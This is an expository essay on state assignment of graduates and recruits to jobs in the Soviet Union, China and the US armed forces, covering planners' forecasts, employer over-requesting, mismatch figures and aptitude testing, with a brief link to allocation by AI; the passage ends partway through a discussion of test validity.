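# State Assignment of Graduates and Recruits to Jobs: The Soviet, Chinese and Military Record and What It Implies for Allocation by AI

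## The three systems and what they were for

Under state assignment to jobs, a public authority decides which post a person will fill and holds that person to it for a time. The best-known civilian examples come from two communist states. The Soviet Union assigned full-time graduates of its universities and technical colleges to their first jobs from 1933 to 1990, under a procedure called graduate distribution (*raspredelenie*). China placed its graduates through unified job assignment (*fenpei*) from the early 1950s into the 1990s. Armed forces still sort recruits and new officers into occupations. Belarus, a former Soviet republic, has a civilian system today and assigned about 98,000 graduates in 2024, according to Moladzbel's *They don't ask you. They assign you* (2026), a campaign group's report.

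Assignment falls between the gentler and harsher means governments use to steer labour. If planners raise pay in Siberia, workers still decide whether to go. If they open a labour exchange, an office that tells job seekers about vacancies, either the worker or the employer can refuse. Forced labour in prison camps is the harshest means. Workers are held in custody, and their training hardly matters. An assigned person draws an ordinary wage, usually works in the occupation he or she trained for and, in the Soviet and military cases though not the Chinese, can leave on a known date.

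The Soviet government used all of these, often together. *The National Politics of Labor Policy* (Grossman, 1977), a conference draft by a US Central Intelligence Agency analyst, describes the mixture at Stalin's death in 1953. The state was drafting young people into technical schools and farmers into industry, and it used forced labour widely in mining, construction and logging. It set wage rates to draw everyone else towards heavy industry and away from food and consumer goods. From the mid-1950s it dropped most of the compulsion on manual workers but kept it for graduates.

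The line between assignment and forced labour is blurred. The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labour as work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not volunteered for, but it exempts compulsory military service. By that definition, a Soviet graduate of the 1940s, who could be imprisoned for not reporting to an assigned job, was arguably doing forced labour, while a conscripted soldier was not. A defender of the system could answer that students accepted the terms when they enrolled. The strength of that answer depends on whether they could have got a degree any other way.

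### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union introduced graduate distribution along with the planned economy. In November 1930, the People's Commissariat of Labor's decision *Reorganization of the Labor Market* turned the labour exchanges into directorates that would train workers and supply them to the economy according to plan. At about the same time, the government announced that unemployment no longer existed, having stopped registering the unemployed and paying them benefits.

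The decree on graduates followed on 15 September 1933. Skachkova's *Молодые специалисты*, a legal history of the "young specialist" (the status of a graduate serving an assigned term), describes the decree's terms. Everyone who finished a higher education institution or a technical college (*tekhnikum*) had to work for five years wherever the people's commissariat, or ministry, that ran the school sent them, on the ground that they had studied at the state's expense. Employers could not give them work outside the speciality they had trained in. *Experts in Russia* (1933), a despatch from Moscow that week in the Otago Daily Times, put the number of students affected at 500,000 or more.

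In 1948 the Council of Ministers cut the term to three years and required graduates to spend it directly in production, not in administrative offices. Popular accounts such as Gateway to Russia's *How Soviet people got a job* date the shorter term to the 1960s, probably because the best-known version of the rules, issued by the ministry of higher education in March 1968, kept the three-year term. Central planners in Moscow approved a distribution plan, and a commission at each school then matched students to the posts the plan had allotted to that school.

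Under the 1968 rules, a commission could let a graduate look for work independently only if the plan held no suitable post and the graduate was disabled, pregnant, or married to a serving soldier or to another specialist on assignment. Yet about 15 per cent of those subject to placement in 1975 had permission to find their own jobs, either because commissions applied the rules loosely or because many graduates fitted the categories. Time in the armed forces counted towards the three-year assignment. A graduate who stayed on full-time for an advanced degree got a new three-year assignment afterwards.

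The rules also restricted employers. A manager could not hire a recent graduate who lacked the official papers, and needed permission from the supervising ministry to dismiss a graduate. This protected young specialists, but it also made bad assignments hard to correct. According to Grossman, the rule had apparently blocked even transfers within the same plant, which would explain why the government introduced a one-year probationary period in July 1972.

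In return, the graduate got a guaranteed job, paid travel and removal costs, and a cash allowance for settling in. Those with families were also to receive housing on favourable terms, a job for their spouse, and nursery and school places for their children. Housing was the weak part of the offer, and a joint resolution of the Party and the government in 1963 named poor living conditions as a main reason why graduates failed to arrive.

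The duty fell only on people who had studied full-time. Evening and correspondence students, most of whom already had jobs, could decline whatever the authorities offered them. Grossman's counts, which come from Soviet statistical yearbooks, show how much this mattered:

| Year | Full-time graduates (thousands) | All specialist graduates (thousands) | Share subject to assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
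| 1955 | 524 | 634 | 83% |
| 1960 | 577 | 827 | 70% |
| 1965 | 558 | 1,025 | 54% |
| 1970 | 938 | 1,664 | 56% |
| 1975 | 1,186 | 1,871 | 63% |

The state's control over graduates was weakest in the mid-1960s, when part-time study was expanding fastest. Grossman's conclusion that control had diminished is right, but it comes from comparing the first year with the last and so misses this low point. After the mid-1960s the government turned back towards full-time courses, and by 1975 it was assigning more than twice as many people as it had twenty years earlier. Nearly two thirds of them, about 752,000, came from technical colleges, so the typical young specialist was a technician.

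These numbers are small relative to the whole economy. Three cohorts of the 1975 size, less those with permission to find their own work, come to about three million people, or a little over 2 per cent of a labour force of 135 million. Most Soviet workers found their own jobs. In the Russian republic in 1974, about 86 per cent of people newly hired by industry had found their jobs without organised help, mostly by reading notice boards and asking at the factory gate.

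By the 1970s the Soviet state assigned jobs, in the strict sense, only to the educated, but other kinds of job placement had once been much more forceful. A law of October 1940 drafted 14- to 17-year-olds into vocational schools and then into four-year assignments. By 1969 the rules for such schools only required officials and managers to have suitable jobs ready. Organised recruitment moved about 5.5 million people off the farms in its first year, 1931, but supplied only about 4 per cent of new hires in the Russian republic by 1972. From 1957, local commissions helped 17-year-olds leaving general schools to find work. In 1966, when two year-groups graduated at once, the government required enterprises to take in school leavers equal to between 0.5 and 10 per cent of their payroll, but did not oblige the teenagers to take the jobs.

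### China

China began assigning graduates to jobs later than the Soviet Union. A school reform in October 1951, about two years after the new government came to power, made the state responsible for their employment. The government then extended assignment to urban workers in general, a practice the Soviet Union was giving up in the 1950s. Freeman's *A Labor Market with Chinese Characteristics* describes a system in which government labour bureaus decided how many people each state enterprise would take on and sent them. The enterprise hired them whether it needed them or not, and its managers had no authority to lay anyone off.

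China had two tracks. Labour bureaus placed urban school leavers in workers' jobs. Education and planning authorities placed university graduates as cadres, the officials and professionals whom the state managed separately. The difference outlasted the early reforms. Hebel and Schucher (1997) found in *Recent Changes in the Chinese Labour System* that young people applying for workers' jobs had been able to approach employers directly since 1986, while the bureaucracy was still placing college graduates in the mid-1990s.

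Two institutions made Chinese job assignments harder to escape than Soviet ones. One was the work unit (*danwei*), the state employer to which every urban worker belonged. It supplied housing and medical care as well as wages, so workers who lost their place lost all three. It also provided a pension, often ran the canteen, and had a say in whether its members could travel or marry. Nobody could move to another unit without official approval.

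The other was household registration (*hukou*), a permit that tied each person's right to live and draw benefits to one place. People with urban registration were entitled to state jobs, schooling, housing and health care, and from the mid-1950s to the 1970s they also got the ration cards needed to buy grain. Villagers needed a temporary certificate to stay in a city for more than three days, and without urban registration they would struggle to find a bed or a meal there. Few villagers ever gained urban registration. Freeman names the army, the Communist Party and a university degree as the three routes, the last because students could move their registration to the university. For a peasant's child, state assignment came at the end of one of the very few routes into urban life, so graduates may not have simply resented it.

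Chinese assignment had no end date, whereas a Soviet engineer's lasted three years. Most Chinese engineers stayed in the work unit they joined. In a 1999 survey, 78 per cent of urban workers said they had only ever had one employer. In return, they got the "iron rice bowl", a job for life with an income and benefits. Pay followed a national grid, with eight grades for manual workers and 24 for white-collar staff, that allowed only small differences between regions and industries. Employers gained some flexibility by hiring temporary workers, who had none of this security.

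China had relatively few graduates to assign for so large a country. Fewer than 100,000 students were enrolled in its universities in 1970, after the Cultural Revolution had wrecked higher education, and between 1978 and 1988 it produced on average under 300,000 graduates a year. The Soviet Union produced 434,000 full-time higher-education graduates in 1975. China's urban system as a whole also left out the people living in the countryside, about 80 per cent of the population, where the communes were responsible for finding work for their members.

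### Armed forces

Armies assign people to jobs because they take in large numbers of young people with little or no military experience at once, and must fill occupations that don't exist in civilian life or that too few recruits know. This became urgent in the First World War, when mass armies needed drivers, mechanics, telegraphers and electricians as well as riflemen. Putting a skilled man in the wrong job wasted his skills and left them missing where they were needed. Britain let engineering workers enlist freely in 1914, and the next year it had to bring many of them back from the ranks to make munitions.

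The United States, which entered the war in 1917, tried to avoid the same mistake. The Army set up a committee on classification under the psychologist Walter Dill Scott. Interviewers recorded each recruit's schooling and civilian trade on a card, and when a unit asked for truck drivers, clerks went through the cards to find them. The modern system descends from that card file. Each enlisted soldier in the US Army trains for a military occupational specialty (MOS), a job with a code such as 11B for an infantryman or 68W for a combat medic. The digits give the broad field and the letter gives the job within it. The same codes describe the posts in every unit, so the Army can count its vacancies and its people in the same categories, which civilian planners seldom could. A separate process places each new officer in a branch, an occupational corps such as infantry or engineers.

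How much choice soldiers have over their jobs depends largely on whether the army drafts them or they volunteer. An army can assign conscripts to jobs after they arrive, with or without asking what they prefer. During the Vietnam War, American draftees served two years and largely took the jobs they were given, while men who enlisted for three could often choose their training. The United States stopped drafting in 1973, and because volunteers can refuse to enlist, the Army has to offer them terms they will accept. Recruits now choose among the specialties for which they qualify and which have training places open, and the contract names the job. They lose that choice once they sign. A first enlistment carries an eight-year obligation, part of it usually in the reserves, and a soldier who fails the training course can be assigned to whatever specialty the Army needs to fill. New officers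 from the military academy at West Point owe five years of active duty.

In return soldiers get pay, housing, medical care and a trade, much as the members of a Chinese work unit did. People inside and outside the communist systems noticed the resemblance. Anatoly Lunacharsky, the first Soviet education commissar, held that training should follow the example of the Red Army, which sent people to specialised work where it needed them without asking what they wanted. Freeman likewise compares how Chinese labour bureaus saw workers to how an army sees conscripts. But the civilian planners had somewhat less control, because a labour bureau with a duty to employ everybody could not write its own list of posts or turn people away, as an army can.

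### The reasons governments gave

The first reason for assigning Soviet graduates to jobs was scarcity. In 1933 the country was industrialising quickly with very few engineers, and rationing them among ministries seemed as natural as rationing steel. Grossman explains the early system as a way to give each branch of the economy and each region its share of a scarce good. This argument weakened as the universities grew. By 1975 the country lacked graduates in particular places and trades more than it lacked graduates overall, yet the duty to take an assigned job applied to philologists as much as to doctors.

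The second reason, that graduates were repaying a free education, has a moral appeal that the first lacks, but it fits the record badly. The Soviet state charged tuition fees in higher education from September 1940 until 1956, and graduates of those years still owed service. The term fell from five years to three while students were paying, and it did not rise again when the fees ended. Evening students owed no service, although the state had taught them too. Nobody seems to have calculated how much service a graduate owed for their education. China came closer to treating assignment as an exchange, but it treated the assigned job as an entitlement rather than a duty. In April 1994 its State Education Commission ruled that students who paid their own way, about a tenth of the total, were no longer entitled to one.

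That ruling makes sense only if assignment was a benefit, which was the third official reason for it. The Soviet constitution of 1977 guaranteed a right to work and also treated avoiding socially useful work as incompatible with socialist principles. *Государственное распределение выпускников медицинских вузов как форма устранения кадрового голода* (Titor 2025), which argues that Russia should bring assignment back for medical graduates, describes the old placement as both a civic duty and a guarantee. In China, full employment was an aim of the plan. When youth unemployment threatened the cities in the 1970s, the government had state enterprises promise older workers that their children could have their jobs if they retired early. The Chongqing Iron and Steel Company hired 8,000 people in 1979; about 90 per cent were employees' children, and over 3,000 of those directly replaced a parent.

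Assignment was also meant to staff places where few people wanted to live. Petrova and Sitnikova (2025), in *Ностальгия, самоопределение и свобода выбора*, count the development of remote regions among the Soviet system's successes, though they judge the system on the whole to have been rigid and often bad for both graduates and the economy. Staffing remote places seems the strongest of the four reasons for assignment, because the problem remains even when graduates are plentiful. Planners also partly created the problem. A government can staff a distant clinic by paying doctors more to work there. The Soviet state did offer higher pay in hard regions, but China's wage grid allowed only small differences. As Freeman points out, the Chinese state did not have to pay people extra to learn a skill or to move, because it could send them. It deliberately kept urban wages and farm prices low to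 free money for heavy industry.

These aims sometimes conflicted. Guaranteeing work for every graduate means creating posts to suit the people available, whereas filling the most important posts means moving people into them. Hebel and Schucher judge that China's permanent jobs served social stability first, and that the country accepted higher economic costs to get it. By that standard, an enterprise full of workers it didn't need was not a failure, though an economist judging it by output would say it was.

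Any authority that assigns people to jobs has five tasks, roughly in this order. It must find out which jobs need filling, judge what each person can do, match people to jobs, and get them to turn up and stay. If the system is to last, enough of them must also accept the state's right to choose for them. An authority that used an AI system to assign jobs would face the same five tasks. Early errors would affect the later tasks, since even a perfect match is wasted if the job did not need doing.

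## How planners learned which jobs needed filling

Planners in Moscow and Beijing could not see for themselves what a machine works in Tallinn or a factory in Sichuan needed, so they relied on enterprises to send in requests for staff. The offices above the enterprises added up these requests, cut them to fit the number of graduates and sent the result down to the schools.

### The route of a request

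A Soviet enterprise's request for graduates began with two documents. One listed its posts and the level of education each required, and the other, a staffing table, gave the number of people in each post. Kamratov (1982), in the Tallinn Polytechnic Institute collection *Проблемы рационального использования трудовых ресурсов*, explains how a ministry could use these to calculate how many specialists its plants needed. Each republic then drafted its part of the distribution plan. Grossman describes how, once Moscow had approved the plan, each school received its own list of the enterprises that would take its graduates and the specialities they would take. The school had to decide who would go where at least four months before graduation.

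Forecasting the need for graduates became a very large task. *Труд в СССР* (1988), an official statistical handbook, reports that the number of higher-education graduates rose from 346,000 a year in 1961–65 to 847,000 a year in 1981–85, and the number of technical-college graduates from 514,000 to 1,265,000. These totals include part-time students, who owed no service, but planners still had to forecast the need for them.

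Hammond (1988), in *Lessons in Matchmaking*, found no complete published description of China's procedure for assigning graduates and pieced it together from documents and interviews with eight Chinese scientists and engineers in the United States. Work units sent the Ministry of Labour and Personnel requests for the number and type of degree holders they wanted. Universities sent lists of their graduating students to the education ministry. The labour ministry ranked the requests by the central plan's priorities and gave each university a list of positions, and the university's staff assigned students to them. One interviewee said the whole matching process at his university took about a month.

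Leo Orleans, an American specialist on Chinese science whose work Hammond draws on, gave a different account. He wrote that the state assigned graduates of the central universities to production ministries. The ministries passed them to their bureaus, the bureaus to companies, and the companies to a particular factory and job. If so, a university could not have told its students what work they would do, because nobody had decided yet. The two accounts may describe different graduates. Provincial authorities placed the graduates of provincial schools.

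Small urban enterprises and many rural collectives, which were outside the state sector, were apparently not considered important enough to request graduates. Planners' totals therefore left out their needs, however urgent.

### Forecasting several years ahead

Planners needed the figures well before anyone graduated, because they also had to decide how many students to train. Soviet higher education followed what Novikov (1980), in *Berufseingliederung der Hochschulabsolventen in der Sowjetunion*, calls the manpower approach, in which the state sets the number of places on each course according to how many people with that training it expects the economy to need.

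In Kamratov's proposed method, for example, the ministry first sets a norm, the number of specialists per 100 employees in a given kind of enterprise. It multiplies the norm by the planned workforce and subtracts the specialists already employed. Then it adds replacements for those who will leave and for some of the *praktiki*, people doing specialist work without the formal education.

A hypothetical factory with 2,000 employees and a norm of 5 specialists per 100 needs 100 specialists. If it has 90 and expects 6 to leave, it asks for 16. If the norm is a tenth too high, at 5.5 per 100, the factory seems to need 110 specialists and asks for 26, over 60 per cent more. The request is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in the norm causes a proportionally much larger error in the number of graduates requested.

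The norms were not good enough for this purpose. Kamratov's version starts from the number of specialists that enterprises had planned to employ, so any past exaggeration would carry over into the new norm. Kamratov also reports that planners calculated a higher need for one type of education when they studied fewer types at a time. Presumably planners who looked only at degree holders did not notice how many of the posts technicians could fill.

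Many authorities had no norms at all. JPRS's *USSR Report* (1983), part of a US government series of translations from the Soviet press, covers a conference in Baku in late 1982. A researcher there said that most all-Union ministries had drawn up norms, but only seven of 120 republic ministries had. The head of planning at the Soviet higher education ministry told the conference that, without norms, the number of specialists in training depended on ministries' orders rather than on each industry's real prospects, and that the ministries had not thought those orders through.

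Even a careful order for graduates was a forecast, because planners fixed the number of places on a course three to five years before the graduates would start work. A student who began a five-year engineering degree in 1978, in the middle of one Soviet five-year plan, graduated in 1983, in the middle of the next. By then the government could have changed its priorities, or the plant could have changed its technology. China had this problem in the 1980s, when the state's priorities had shifted to energy, transport, communications and materials. These sectors were all short of scientists and technicians, while the traditional heavy industries had a surplus.

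Communist Romania, which planned its graduate numbers in a similar way, did no better. *Human Capital for a Planned Economy* (2020) compares the flow of graduates with output in industry, agriculture and services, and finds that the two consistently did not match. Service output grew significantly while the number of specialists trained for services hardly changed.

Universities in market economies face the same lag, and their students often guess wrong about which skills employers will want. But each student guesses separately, and a graduate who finds no work in one field can immediately try another. A mistake in the plan affected a whole cohort, and the graduates could not easily leave their posts to try another field.

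### Why employers asked for too many people

In 1986 Chinese work units requested 700,000 new graduates, and only 321,000 existed. The plan could meet 46 per cent of the requests.

Part of that gap was real. Hammond cites an estimate that the Cultural Revolution's damage to the universities had deprived China of between 900,000 and a million scientists and technicians who would have been in their thirties in 1985. But employers also had good reasons to ask for people they could not use.

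The Hungarian economist János Kornai gave the best-known explanation in *Resource constrained versus demand constrained systems* (1979). A firm with a "hard" budget constraint can spend only what it can afford, so it has reason to hire an engineer only if the engineer's work is worth the salary. If the state covers a firm's losses almost automatically, its budget constraint is "soft" and its demand for inputs becomes nearly insatiable. Such a firm can always find the money for another engineer, but shortages of materials or people hold up its production, so a sensible manager collects as many of both as possible. Kornai (1986) later treated softness as a matter of degree. A firm's budget is softer the more confident the firm is that somebody will pay for its overspending, whether through a subsidy, a tax exemption or an easy loan.

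This accounts well for labour hoarding, the practice of requesting or keeping more staff than an employer can use. A Chinese manager lost little by keeping an idle engineer, because the state ultimately paid the salary. If the manager let the engineer go, he might not get another when there was work to do. Managers therefore blocked transfers as well as inflating their requests for staff.

Soviet evidence, however, suggests that firms' demand for labour was not insatiable. Granick (1979), in *Labor Markets in the USSR*, a colloquium draft that gives no sources for its figures, explains that each enterprise had a fixed sum for wages, which depended on its output. If managers hired people who added little to production, they had less to pay everyone else. Granick reports that in 1973 employers turned away about 26 per cent of the job seekers whom labour offices sent to them, although they had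 told those offices that they had vacancies.

In Granick's account, however, enterprises still had a reason to inflate their requests. At the start of each five-year plan, the state calculated an enterprise's wage fund from its planned number of employees and their mix of skills. An enterprise approved for more engineers' posts would therefore get a larger fund, which it then had some freedom to spend as it chose. So a manager could gain from having many approved posts even if he was slow to fill them, which would explain why enterprises listed vacancies and then rejected applicants.

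In some industries, managers could also raise their own pay by employing more workers. V. Ponizov, a labour expert at the state planning committee (Gosplan), explained in a 1983 article translated by JPRS that the state sorted enterprises into groups and paid their managers accordingly. In machine building, the number of production staff was one of the main criteria for a higher group. Moving up a group raised a director's salary there by about 26 roubles a month, or 12 per cent. Ponizov considered such increases too small to be much of an incentive, but he recognised that basing the groups on staff numbers gave managers a direct interest in having more workers.

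Economists have also questioned whether soft budgets are the root of the problem. *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995) shows that they raise a firm's demand for inputs only under certain conditions. Bajt (1991), in *Irrelevance of the Soft Budget Constraint for the Shortage Phenomenon*, argues that firms seem to want ever more because they cannot rely on deliveries. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* traces soft budgets themselves to a lack of knowledge, in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central office can gather what people know about their own circumstances.

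If Kornai is right, making enterprises pay for their graduates should reduce requests, but if Bajt is right, enterprises will keep asking for too many until they can trust the supply. Bajt's explanation seems stronger for graduates, because rationing alone can lead employers to inflate their requests, even if they all have hard budgets and want only the people they need.

Suppose employers need D graduates a year, schools supply only S, and planners cut all requests in the same proportion. In the first year employers ask for D, so the fill rate, the share of requests that planners meet, is S/D. In the second year each employer allows for the cut by dividing its need by the previous year's fill rate, which raises total requests and lowers the fill rate. If employers keep doing this, the fill rate is multiplied by S/D every year. The table uses the Chinese supply of 321,000 and a hypothetical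 need of 400,000.

| Year | True need | Requests | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 400,000 | 498,000 | 64% |
| 3 | 400,000 | 621,000 | 52% |
| 4 | 400,000 | 774,000 | 41% |

No work unit gains when they all exaggerate their requests. A unit that needs ten engineers gets eight every year, as it would if every unit told the truth. But a unit that keeps asking for ten while the others exaggerate gets only four by the fourth year, so no unit can stop exaggerating without getting fewer engineers.

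Planners, meanwhile, can no longer work out the true need from the total number of requests. The actual 700,000 requests of 1986 fall between the third and fourth years of the table. But requests would also reach about 700,000 in the ninth year if the true need were only 350,000, and 700,000 could also have been the true need.

China's planners ranked requests by the priorities of the plan rather than cutting them all equally, so a favoured project might get everyone it asked for while an ordinary factory got nobody. Projects at the top of the ranking would have less reason to inflate their numbers, but everyone else would have a reason to exaggerate how important their work was, which is harder to check than a headcount.

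### What a job title left out

Even an honest request could lead to a bad assignment, because it contained so little information. The instructor who matched students to posts at a Chinese university often knew only the work unit's name and location. One of Hammond's interviewees was among 13 civil engineers whom the university sent to a construction unit. The match looked good from the unit's name, but the unit needed chemical engineers, so the 13 had to change fields.

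This counted as a success in the totals, because a unit had asked for graduates and received them. A national balance of engineers would have shown 13 vacancies filled. Only someone who knew the unit's daily work could have seen the mistake, and the procedure kept such people away from the students until after the assignment.

Soviet job lists had a similar weakness. Kamratov complained that the standard lists were not based on a serious study of what people in each post did, and that those who estimated staffing needs tended to raise the level of education required. Four Estonian ministries had no significant shortage of workers overall, yet their figures showed a shortage of people with degrees. Some of that shortage may have reflected inflated education requirements rather than a real need for graduates.

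Some of the information did not yet exist when the employer filled in the form. A request made a year ahead might describe a job in an unfinished workshop, or on a project that the ministry later cancelled. A longer form would have helped the 13 engineers, but not in these cases.

### How many graduates were in the wrong job

The fullest Chinese figures come from a survey of more than 10,000 specialist technical staff in Shanghai, reported by the newspaper *Keji Ribao* in 1987 and cited by Hammond. Of these staff, 19.8 per cent were in jobs that did not particularly suit their training. Another 16.5 per cent were dissatisfied even though their jobs suited their training, and 25.2 per cent had too little work or none.

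In the same years that employers were asking for more than twice as many graduates as there were, a quarter of the technical staff in China's leading industrial city did not have enough to do. Hoarding by employers can explain this more easily than a general shortage can.

However, the survey covered people at every stage of their careers, so it does not measure how often first assignments went wrong. An engineer might have started in a suitable job and lost the work when a project ended. The share of idle specialists was also probably lower outside Shanghai, because surplus staff tended to collect in big cities and Shanghai was one of the most popular places to live. A national survey of over 30,000 middle-aged technical people in more than 500 enterprises found that 11.2 per cent were not used effectively at all, but gave no causes. Hammond thinks that most science and technology graduates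 may have been well matched and that nobody can know the precise extent of the problem.

Soviet figures are more precise about one thing, whether people worked at the level for which they had trained. Tartu, in the same Tallinn collection as Kamratov, calculated this for machine building and metalworking in Estonia in 1979:

| Level of education | People with it per 100 posts requiring it | Share of those posts that they filled | Share of these people working in such posts |
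|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 77 | 62% | 80% |
| Technical college | 101 | 50% | 49% |
| Vocational school | 12 | 10% | 83% |

The industry had almost exactly as many technicians as posts for them, so the planners had got the total right. Yet about half of the technicians worked in other posts, and people with other kinds of education filled half of the technicians' posts. Tartu partly excuses this, since technicians can do many different jobs. But many plants also had no standard list of posts, and their personnel officers worked on the principle that any specialist, whatever the field or level, was more useful than someone with no special training.

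An employer who thinks like that will ask for specialists in general and take whoever comes. Some of the technicians must have been doing engineers' work, because the industry was short of degree holders. Others took jobs below their qualifications. Granick says that about a third of the technical-college graduates in Soviet industry were manual workers in 1975, and he attributes this to an education system that trained more people than there were skilled jobs for.

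Neither source counts people who worked at the right level but in the wrong field, like the Chinese civil engineers. Tartu mentions imbalances between specialities but gives no numbers. The Estonian percentages also depend on the enterprises' lists of posts being accurate. If a plant demanded a degree for work that a technician could do, a technician suited to the job would count as a misuse of talent.

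Mismatch persisted after assignment ended. According to HSE, a Moscow university, almost 33 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women with degrees in market-era Russia said that their work had nothing to do with their degree. This question differs from those asked in Shanghai and Estonia, so the figures do not show which system matched people to jobs better. They do suggest that planners should not be judged against a perfect match. But a Russian who leaves engineering for a better-paid job in sales has usually chosen to, whereas few of the idle engineers in Shanghai could have left.

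### What the planners tried

Both governments knew about these problems, and their first response was to plan earlier. By 1982 Soviet schools were placing students in 223 specialities two years before graduation, and the Moscow Mining Institute was drawing up five-year placement plans. In 1983 China's State Council approved experiments in which the authorities would prepare assignment plans a year in advance. Schools and employers had more time to talk, and Soviet students who knew where they were going could prepare. But employers also had to predict their needs further ahead, and such predictions had already caused much of the trouble. A Gosplan official admitted in Baku that even the Mining Institute had not properly coordinated its annual and five-year plans.

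China's 1983 experiments also included a probationary year, like the Soviet one of 1972, and let work units interview and test graduates before accepting them. How far China carried out these measures is uncertain. Orleans thought that direct contact between students and employers before assignment remained extremely limited. Probation also relies on the employer to report a bad match, and an employer who hoards staff has little reason to report one.

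In July 1979 the Soviet leadership tried to curb the requests by capping the number of people each enterprise could employ. Fominykh, another contributor to the Tallinn collection, thought the caps necessary because enterprises had created more jobs than they needed or could fill. But a cap does nothing to improve how an enterprise uses the people it has. Fominykh therefore wanted enterprises to pay part of the cost of training their specialists out of profits, with higher charges for those whose productivity lagged. This would have made unnecessary requests cost enterprises money for the first time. It would not have worked if the state then made up the lost profits, as Kornai would have expected it to do.

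China tried to describe jobs better. In July 1985, 51 work units began testing a "professional appointment system", which required every post to have stated duties, pay and length of tenure. If universities had received such descriptions, the 13 civil engineers might have gone elsewhere. But the units seem to have applied the system to existing employees, not new graduates.

The Russian republic's higher education ministry used computers to cut the time it took to draw up a placement plan for 100,000 young specialists from several months to one week. This especially interested the people at the Baku conference. It saved a great deal of clerical work and might have let planners use more recent requests, but it did not correct requests that employers had inflated.

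In 1985 China experimented with bypassing the ministries by letting most of the universities under its education ministry arrange jobs directly with employers. These universities placed 63.8 per cent of their graduates that way, while the state directly assigned 23.6 per cent. Schools and employers could discuss what a job involved. But too few graduates went to key projects, the interior and the countryside, and officials reversed the policy within a year. In 1986 the state directly assigned 69 per cent of the graduates. That July the State Council acknowledged that China had still not fundamentally stopped the "overstocking, wasting and misusing" of its scientists and technicians.

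## How planners judged people

Soviet commissions and Chinese universities decided which graduate got which post using marks, references and a file on each graduate's politics and family. The US armed forces rely mainly on a test, and they have spent decades checking how well its scores predict performance. Neither civilian system seems to have checked how well its marks and references predicted performance.

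### Marks, references and files

Soviet institutes marked examinations on a scale with only three passing grades, 3, 4 and 5. A commission could use marks to tell the best students from the weakest, but they were little help in distinguishing among the many in between.

The institute also kept a personal file (*lichnoe delo*) on each student. It contained a questionnaire on matters such as nationality, relatives abroad and membership of the Komsomol, the Party's youth league. It also held a character reference (*kharakteristika*) signed by officials of the institute and its political organisations. The references described many students in the same stock phrases, such as "politically literate and morally stable", which could not help anyone choose between two engineers. But a bad reference or an awkward answer on the questionnaire could keep a graduate out of secret defence work.

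Social origin mattered most at admission. In the 1920s and early 1930s Soviet universities favoured the children of workers and poor peasants and turned away many children of priests, merchants and nobles. The government lifted these restrictions in December 1935, only two years after graduate distribution began.

Family background mattered for much longer in China. The Chinese personal file (*dang'an*) began at school and followed the person to the work unit. It held marks, teachers' comments, political assessments and the family's class label, such as "poor peasant" or "landlord", which children inherited from their fathers. Students could not read their own files, so they could not correct a mistake or answer a malicious remark. In the early 1970s, universities chose their students by political recommendation. China restored the national entrance examination in 1977, so the graduates of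 the 1980s had at least passed a common academic test. It dropped most class labels in 1979.

The person who knew most about a Chinese graduate was usually the class adviser (*banzhuren*), an instructor who looked after one group of students throughout their degree. According to Hammond, advisers generally knew each student's abilities, personality and preferences, but knew too little about the work units to make much use of this. An adviser might know that one student was a careful experimenter and another a good organiser, but not know which unit needed an experimenter and which needed an organiser.

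Advisers also had their own ideas of merit. One of Hammond's interviewees graduated first in a class of 120 after an eight-year programme, but his adviser passed him over for the best jobs because he was "not a good student". To this adviser, a good student took part in political activities, mixed easily with others and came from a well-connected family. The interviewee was bookish, stayed out of politics and came from an ordinary family.

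The only source for this story is an interview with the man who lost out, though another interviewee, who also graduated at the top of his class, said that some of the brightest students refused to compete on such terms. Some of the adviser's criteria were better than others. Getting on with colleagues matters in a work unit that people rarely leave, but a well-connected family has no bearing on how well someone does research. The adviser may simply have been doing favours in this case.

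### The American entrance test

Soviet psychologists tested workers' aptitudes in the 1920s, but a Party decree of July 1936 condemned psychological testing in schools, and aptitude testing in industry soon collapsed as well. The United States kept testing, and since 1976 all its armed services have used the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB). The current version has ten subtests, which cover vocabulary, reading, arithmetic problems, school mathematics, general science, electronics, cars, workshop tools, mechanical principles and the ability to picture how parts fit together.

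The services use the results twice. They first combine the two verbal and two mathematical subtests into a general score, the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which they use to help decide whether an applicant may enlist. The score is a percentile, so an applicant with a score of 40 has done at least as well as 40 per cent of a national sample of young people. According to CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, the services group these scores into categories, of which Category I is the highest. Category IV runs from the 10th to the 30th percentile, and anyone in Category V, below that, is ineligible.

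Each service then adds up selected subtests to get composite scores for different groups of jobs. Official ASVAB, the test programme's website, lists the formulas. The Air Force's electronic composite adds arithmetic, mathematics, electronics and general science, while its administrative composite adds the verbal score and mathematics. The Navy has 15 composites. The Army calculates nine of its ten by giving different weights to all the subtests. A recruit who wants a particular job must reach the minimum score on its composite.

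### What a validity coefficient means

Psychologists express how well a test predicts performance as a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's test scores and some later measure of how they did. It is 0 if there is no straight-line relationship between the two and 1 if the relationship is perfect. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives a hypothetical example of 400 people with a coefficient of 0.40, a fairly ordinary value in practice:

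| Test score | Unacceptable in the job | Adequate | Above average | Superior | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 40 | 11 | 2 | 100 |
| Middle | 16 | 144 | 24 | 16 | 200 |
| High | 2 | 53 | 30 | 15 | 100 |
| All | 65 | 237 | 65 | 33 | 400 |

An employer who took all 400 would have 65 unacceptable workers, or 16 per cent. If the employer rejected the 100 low scorers, only 18 of the remaining 300, or 6 per cent, would be unacceptable. But the employer would also turn away 53 people who could do the job, 13 of them better than average. The scores account for 16 per cent of the variation in performance (the square of the coefficient), so most of it has other causes.

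An army with plenty of applicants can accept this loss. A Chinese labour bureau that had to find work for everyone would have gained nothing by using such a test to reject people. It could have used the scores only to match people to jobs, which is harder.

The size of the coefficient also depends on what counts as performance. For decades the services compared test scores with marks in training courses, which came largely from written tests. Some of the correlation may therefore have reflected a talent for written tests. In the 1980s, at much greater expense, the services had more than 15,000 people in about 30 jobs carry out parts of their work, such as changing a tyre or dismantling a mine, while an examiner scored each step.

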